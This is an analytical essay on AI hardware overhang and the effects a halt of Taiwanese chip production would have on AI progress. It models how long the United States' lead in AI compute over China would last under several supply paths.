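*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that racing ahead would be suicidal. It replies to the overhang argument by pointing out that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware himself. It also argues that using all available hardware might not keep progress gradual, because an AI that needed much of the world's computing power to run could discover better algorithms, and thousands of copies could soon run on the same chips.

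Other critics doubt that progress would catch up at all. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023) reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good precedent. The closest is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of World War II, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again.

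Heninger's explanation is that a pause weakens what progress depends on, because investors leave quickly, talented people leave more slowly, and chipmakers invest less when one of their main markets is paused. A commenter on the essay proposed American aircraft carriers as a counterexample, since the fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War after years of treaty limits. Heninger thought the tonnage data were too unreliable and that the number of ships a country built depended on the international situation rather than a backlog of technology. The carriers are a better example of a higher restart through extra investment than of an overhang.

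The dispute has become more practical. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development.

### Why a chip halt is different

An overhang can build up during a pause on training because factories keep making chips, but after a loss of fabs those chips wouldn't exist. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that the overhang argument clearly doesn't apply to some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive, which a fab loss would do. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* similarly favored pausing chip factories over pausing training, arguing that a five-year delay in opening a factory is harder to make up than a delay in software.

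The economist Li Gan's model makes it possible to compare the two. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Applying the same equations to a two-year interruption at the start of the period gives:

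| | Research banned, chips still arrive | Chips stop, research continues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the research done after two years | None | 76% |
| Compute at that point | 16 times the starting level | Starting level |
| Time still needed | 6.5 months | 6.3 months |
| Total delay | 12.5 months | 12.3 months |

The delays are almost the same, but the pace of progress is very different. After the ban, developers would get through the whole period in about six months instead of 18. With the chip halt, the same progress would take two and a half years, most of it while no chips were arriving. The inputs are illustrative judgments, many from the AI Futures Project, so the comparison is more informative than the exact numbers.

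In another example, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped at the start of an agreed pause. After both countries had paused for two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because its compute would have kept growing. Without new chips, the pause would not have shortened the catch-up time.

One argument for a jump in AI progress after a chip halt comes from a critic of the overhang argument. *Against argument from overhang risk* holds that an ordinary pause would reduce investment, research and hiring along with hardware, so several bottlenecks would remain afterwards. But it says a spike would be much less surprising if only one input, such as hardware production, had stopped while everything else continued at full speed. Losing the fabs would be closer to that case than a ban on research would, though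 the recession and the lack of chips for experiments would slow the other inputs too.

### Whether capability could jump

Most algorithms that researchers found during the halt would already be in use when new chips arrived. Adding chips at the old rate would therefore restore growth in computing power without causing a sudden jump in capability.

The freeze model implies that algorithms would improve slowly at first after chip deliveries resume. With β and λ both at 1, they improve about 1.6-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the second, compared with 3.5-fold per year before the halt. Compared with the same model without a halt, AI is 17 months behind when deliveries resume, about 20 months behind a year later and 22 after two years. The delay approaches two years because progress in algorithms depends on all the experimental compute used so far, and that total remains lower than it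 would have been without the halt. Most of the time that better algorithms save during the halt would therefore be lost after deliveries resume.

The model leaves out the backlog of ideas that work only in large training runs. Suppose testing them at scale tripled the efficiency of the best algorithms within a few months. Effective compute grew 8.75-fold a year before the halt, so this would recover about six months of lost progress. Users would see a jump, but AI would still be more than a year behind.

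A single developer's compute could grow faster than the industry's. If deliveries resumed at the old level, the first year would add 1.5 times the existing stock, bringing the world's total to 2.5 times its starting level. A developer that owned 10% of the old chips and bought 25% of the new ones would end that year with almost five times the compute it started with.

Even that developer's first model trained mainly on new chips would probably not appear until nine months to a year after the fabs restarted, because manufacturing would take five months, followed by installation and a training run of three months or more. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts leave out such delays between getting compute and deploying a model.

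Developers also learn from each step up in the size of their training runs. AI Impacts argues that a very large run goes better if the developer did one a tenth as large a year earlier. A company that skipped the intermediate size might waste much of its new compute on a failed run. Training would also compete for chips with customers who had gone without for two years, and serving those customers would bring in money sooner.

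Chip deliveries could rise most abruptly after a short blockade, because partly finished GPUs stranded in Taiwan would be completed and shipped along with the first new ones. Nvidia's work in process in January 2026 was worth about as much as the four big American chip designers spent on components in two months at the 2025 pace. Finishing all of it at once would briefly speed up deliveries, but would only supply chips that the blockade had delayed.

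## How the balance between the United States and China would shift

If chip production in Taiwan halted, the United States would lose far more new AI computing power than China would, but it would start with about seven times as much as China. Analysts disagree about which country would suffer more, partly because some look at AI and others at the whole economy. Writing for CFR in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao argued that American AI growth depends on Taiwan, while China is already preparing to manage without it. In October, Daniel Carey of Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

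Others think America's larger stock of chips would keep it ahead for some years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the closest published argument, but it is about a deliberate American slowdown rather than a loss of fabs.

### Which country depends more on Taiwan

Hsiao's evidence about the United States is that many American AI systems need Taiwanese suppliers. These include Nvidia's and AMD's systems and Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house chip, which TSMC manufactures. She doubts that new American factories will make a meaningful difference before the competition with China reaches a decisive stage. Her evidence about China is that its regulators have proposed stopping companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using overseas foundries, including TSMC, for advanced chips.

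That proposal is weak evidence that China is ready, because regulators would have little need for it if Chinese companies no longer wanted TSMC's chips. China also gets much of its computing power from Nvidia, which depends on TSMC. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* projects that American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would end new supplies of those chips, whether Chinese companies had planned to buy, smuggle or rent them.

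China's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories is falling. UBS estimates that domestic chipmakers supplied 40% of China's AI processors in 2025 and could supply nearly 90% in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If so, China would lose only about a tenth of its new processors if Taiwan's production halted in 2028, while the United States would still lose most of its own.

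Carey's estimate comes from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. They make it possible to count indirect dependence on chips. Suppose a carmaker spends 1% of its revenue on chips and 10% on electronic components, and the component makers spend 20% of theirs on chips. Chips then account for 1% plus 2%, or 3%, of the price of a car. Economists can do this for all industries and all stages of production at once:

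x = (I − A)⁻¹ × y

Here y is the final demand for each industry's products, A is the table of inputs per dollar of output, and x is the output each industry must produce to meet that demand. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Carey uses such tables to model a shock to Taiwan's supply and a decoupling of supply chains.

The figure of 2.7 therefore covers the whole economy. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* (Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues, 2023) lists electronics, information technology and motor vehicles among the industries that chip shortages can badly damage. China has more of this manufacturing relative to its size than the United States does, which probably explains much of the difference.

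The 2.7 figure is a poor guide for AI compute. An input-output table counts a dollar of chips in a washing machine the same as a dollar of chips in a server. National accounts also usually treat servers as investments rather than inputs, because they last for years, so the table can miss much of what AI developers depend on.

Bloomberg Economics also expects China's economic loss to be 1.7 times America's in a war and 2.8 times in a blockade. Hsiao and Carey can both be right, because the United States could lose more AI growth while China loses more of its other output. A deep Chinese recession would still hurt Chinese AI. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income and are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

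### How much computing power each country has

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1, according to Epoch AI. The ratio is about twice as high when measured by ownership. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned 71% of the total and Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

The similar American percentages are a coincidence, because one covers all chips located in the United States and the other covers five companies' chips anywhere in the world. The Chinese percentages differ mainly because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods, one of which starts with chips named in indictments and press investigations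 and adjusts for undetected cases, giving a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the likely sales of each, giving 700,000.

The same analysis implies that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and its own production. The smuggled chips brought its total to nearly 1.9 million, about 9% of the world's 20 million. That share is close to the 10% in the estimate by location.

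Neither percentage includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply, according to Hindustan Times. Including rented chips would bring the total at the end of 2025 to roughly 2.5 million H100e. But China would probably lose these chips first in a war. Most are in Southeast Asia, some belong to American companies such as Oracle, and the US Commerce Department has already made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's best chips abroad.

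80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in AI compute at roughly 16 to 1, close to the ratio by ownership. The 7.2 to 1 ratio is better for estimating what China could use during a halt in Taiwanese chip production, because it counts smuggled chips, which work as well as legal ones.

China's large data centers are also much smaller than America's. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100e, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. The last building in that forecast can hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer chips, but it would add only 37,000 H100e with about three-quarters of its racks in use.

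### What China could make by itself

Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so together they will provide only as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents. The Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce even less, only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States, according to the Hudson Institute.

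SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Huawei's processors. It cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's 3 nm process. A brief from ICLE, a law and economics center, quotes the analyst Gregory Allen's estimate that export controls have limited SMIC's 7 nm output to the "low tens of thousands" of wafers a month. SMIC had planned to make hundreds of thousands.

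Some of Huawei's past output also depended on Taiwan. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found that TSMC made the dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) and Samsung or SK Hynix made the memory. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire says that TSMC no longer makes Chinese AI chips, so a halt in Taiwan would leave China's current production lines running. But Huawei's recent sales overstate what those lines can produce without foreign parts.

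High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit than processors. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Its estimate for that year divides Huawei's chips by their source of memory:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of other types, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
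| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce.

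The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. That is plausible only if the starting figure excludes most Huawei chips with foreign or slower memory, because Nvidia's 2026 output is nearly 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only 26 times Huawei's total output.

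After a halt, most of Nvidia's planned output would never arrive, so Huawei's output is better compared with replacement supply. On the low path for that supply, factories outside Taiwan and China would deliver about 0.9 million H100e in the first year, about as much as Huawei produces in 2026.

### How long China would need to catch up

If the American stock stopped growing, the time until China matched it would be:

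years to parity = ln(starting ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth of China's stock)

If the United States starts with 7.2 times as much AI compute as China and its stock stays constant, China would catch up in 2.8 years by doubling its own stock every year, or in 4.9 years by growing it 50% a year. If the United States starts with 16 times as much, China would need 4 years at the faster rate or 6.8 years at the slower one.

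Both growth rates look too high for the first two years. If the world had 40 million H100e in autumn 2026, the United States would have about 29 million and China about 4 million, based on their national shares. To double its stock every year, China would have to add 4 million H100e in the first year, 8 million in the second and 16 million in the third. Even to grow by 50% a year, it would have to add 2 million in the first year and 3 million in the second.

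Huawei could make only about 1 million in 2028 with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will receive 65% of CXMT's HBM that year, with the rest going to companies such as Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba. If those companies used their share as well as Huawei, China would produce about 1.5 million in total.

Production could rise much faster after that. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. If other Chinese companies' output stayed in the same proportion to Huawei's, China would make 18 to 27 million in total.

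The table compares two Chinese paths with the American stock, in millions of H100e. Both paths add 1 million in 2027 and 1.5 million in 2028. On the slower path, production then doubles every year. On the faster one, it reaches 6 million in 2029 and 22 million in 2030. The American columns use the low and high paths for replacement supply, with an assumed 72% going to the United States.

| End of year | US, no new chips | US, low path | US, high path | China, slower | China, faster |
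|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 29 | 29 | 31 | 5 | 5 |
| 2028 | 29 | 31 | 39 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2029 | 29 | 35 | 55 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 2030 | 29 | 43 | 82 | 15.5 | 34.5 |

If the United States received no new chips, it would still have more than four times China's computing power after two years. China could catch up in late 2030, about four years after the loss, if its output followed the faster path. On the slower path, it would have only about half the American total by then. Even a low replacement supply would keep the United States ahead through 2030. China could pass the United States in 2031 if Chinese output stayed on the faster path, but would remain far behind if American supply followed the high path.

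The table leaves out chip failures. It may also set China's starting point too high, because Chinese companies' share of the world's compute was falling before 2026. The faster path assumes that a war would not interrupt China's purchases of foreign chipmaking tools and materials, which seems optimistic.

H100e also overstates how useful Huawei's chips are for training, because their software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chips compare better in memory bandwidth, which matters for running models for users. By that measure, Huawei's 2028 output would equal 2.8 million H100s instead of 1 million.

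### What a lead in chips means for AI capability

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not learn from American work. Chinese developers distill American models, adopt proven methods, and buy training material first developed for American companies.

ChinaTalk argues that limits on American compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability requires several times as much compute, so a developer that loses a large share of its chips falls back less than one might expect. The argument applies fairly well to a loss of Taiwan's fabs, which would also cut off most of China's imported chips, unlike a slowdown by American companies alone. But if China came too close, American companies could not quickly end a chip shortage as they could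 a voluntary slowdown.

A given advantage in chips would also amount to a longer lead in time than it does now. At the 17.5-fold yearly growth in effective compute estimated for leading developers, a sevenfold difference in training compute equals about eight months of progress. If compute stopped growing and algorithms improved as in the freeze model with β at 1, making up that difference through algorithmic progress alone would take about five years. Chinese developers could shorten this by distilling existing American models.

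A single Chinese project could also catch up with its American rivals in compute much sooner than China as a whole could catch up with the United States. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. In the group's scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it into one national project. If China had 10% instead, the same policy would give the project about 2.7 million H100e in autumn 2026, nearly 7% of the world's stock. By comparison, OpenAI used about 9% at the end of 2025.

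A Chinese project could therefore approach the size of a leading American developer without any new chips, although it would have to combine Nvidia and Huawei hardware that does not work together easily. The United States could respond by pooling its own chips, of which it has far more.

### Simulation games and models

In the forum simulation of a Taiwan invasion, pooling American chips cuts the American developer's delay from at least a year to about a month. A Chinese developer that was six or seven months behind and kept its pace would win only if the United States did not pool its chips. This result follows almost directly from the author's assumptions about how far chip deliveries fall and how many chips the government can reassign.

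The results of role-playing games depend even more on the games' design. In Intelligence Rising, players act for governments and AI companies and decide how to respond to each other and to new AI capabilities. Its organizers have stressed how destabilizing races between the players can be. The game can reveal responses that planners had not considered, such as a company refusing to give up its chips or a government making an unexpected deal. It cannot measure how much compute a country would lose, because the organizers or the rules decide that. If China won most games after a war over Taiwan, the reason could be a rule about chip supply rather than the real balance between the countries.

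### If China controlled working fabs

All these estimates assume that nobody receives chips from Taiwan. If China instead captured the fabs and packaging plants intact and had them running at the start of 2028, memory supply would limit its production unless South Korea agreed to sell it HBM.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory in 2028. If access to TSMC's processes and packaging let Huawei close that gap completely, its 2028 output would rise from 1 million to about 9 million H100e. If other Chinese designers' output rose in the same proportion, national output would be nearly 14 million. China's stock of computing power could then pass that of the United States during 2029 if the American stock had stopped growing. That would be about a year earlier than on China's faster growth path without Taiwan's factories.

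China would probably need longer than that, because Huawei would have to redesign its chips for TSMC's processes and the fabs would still depend on their Taiwanese engineers and foreign suppliers. The United States would almost certainly press those suppliers to stop deliveries, and it would have strong support from Japan and the Netherlands if the war had already drawn in its allies.
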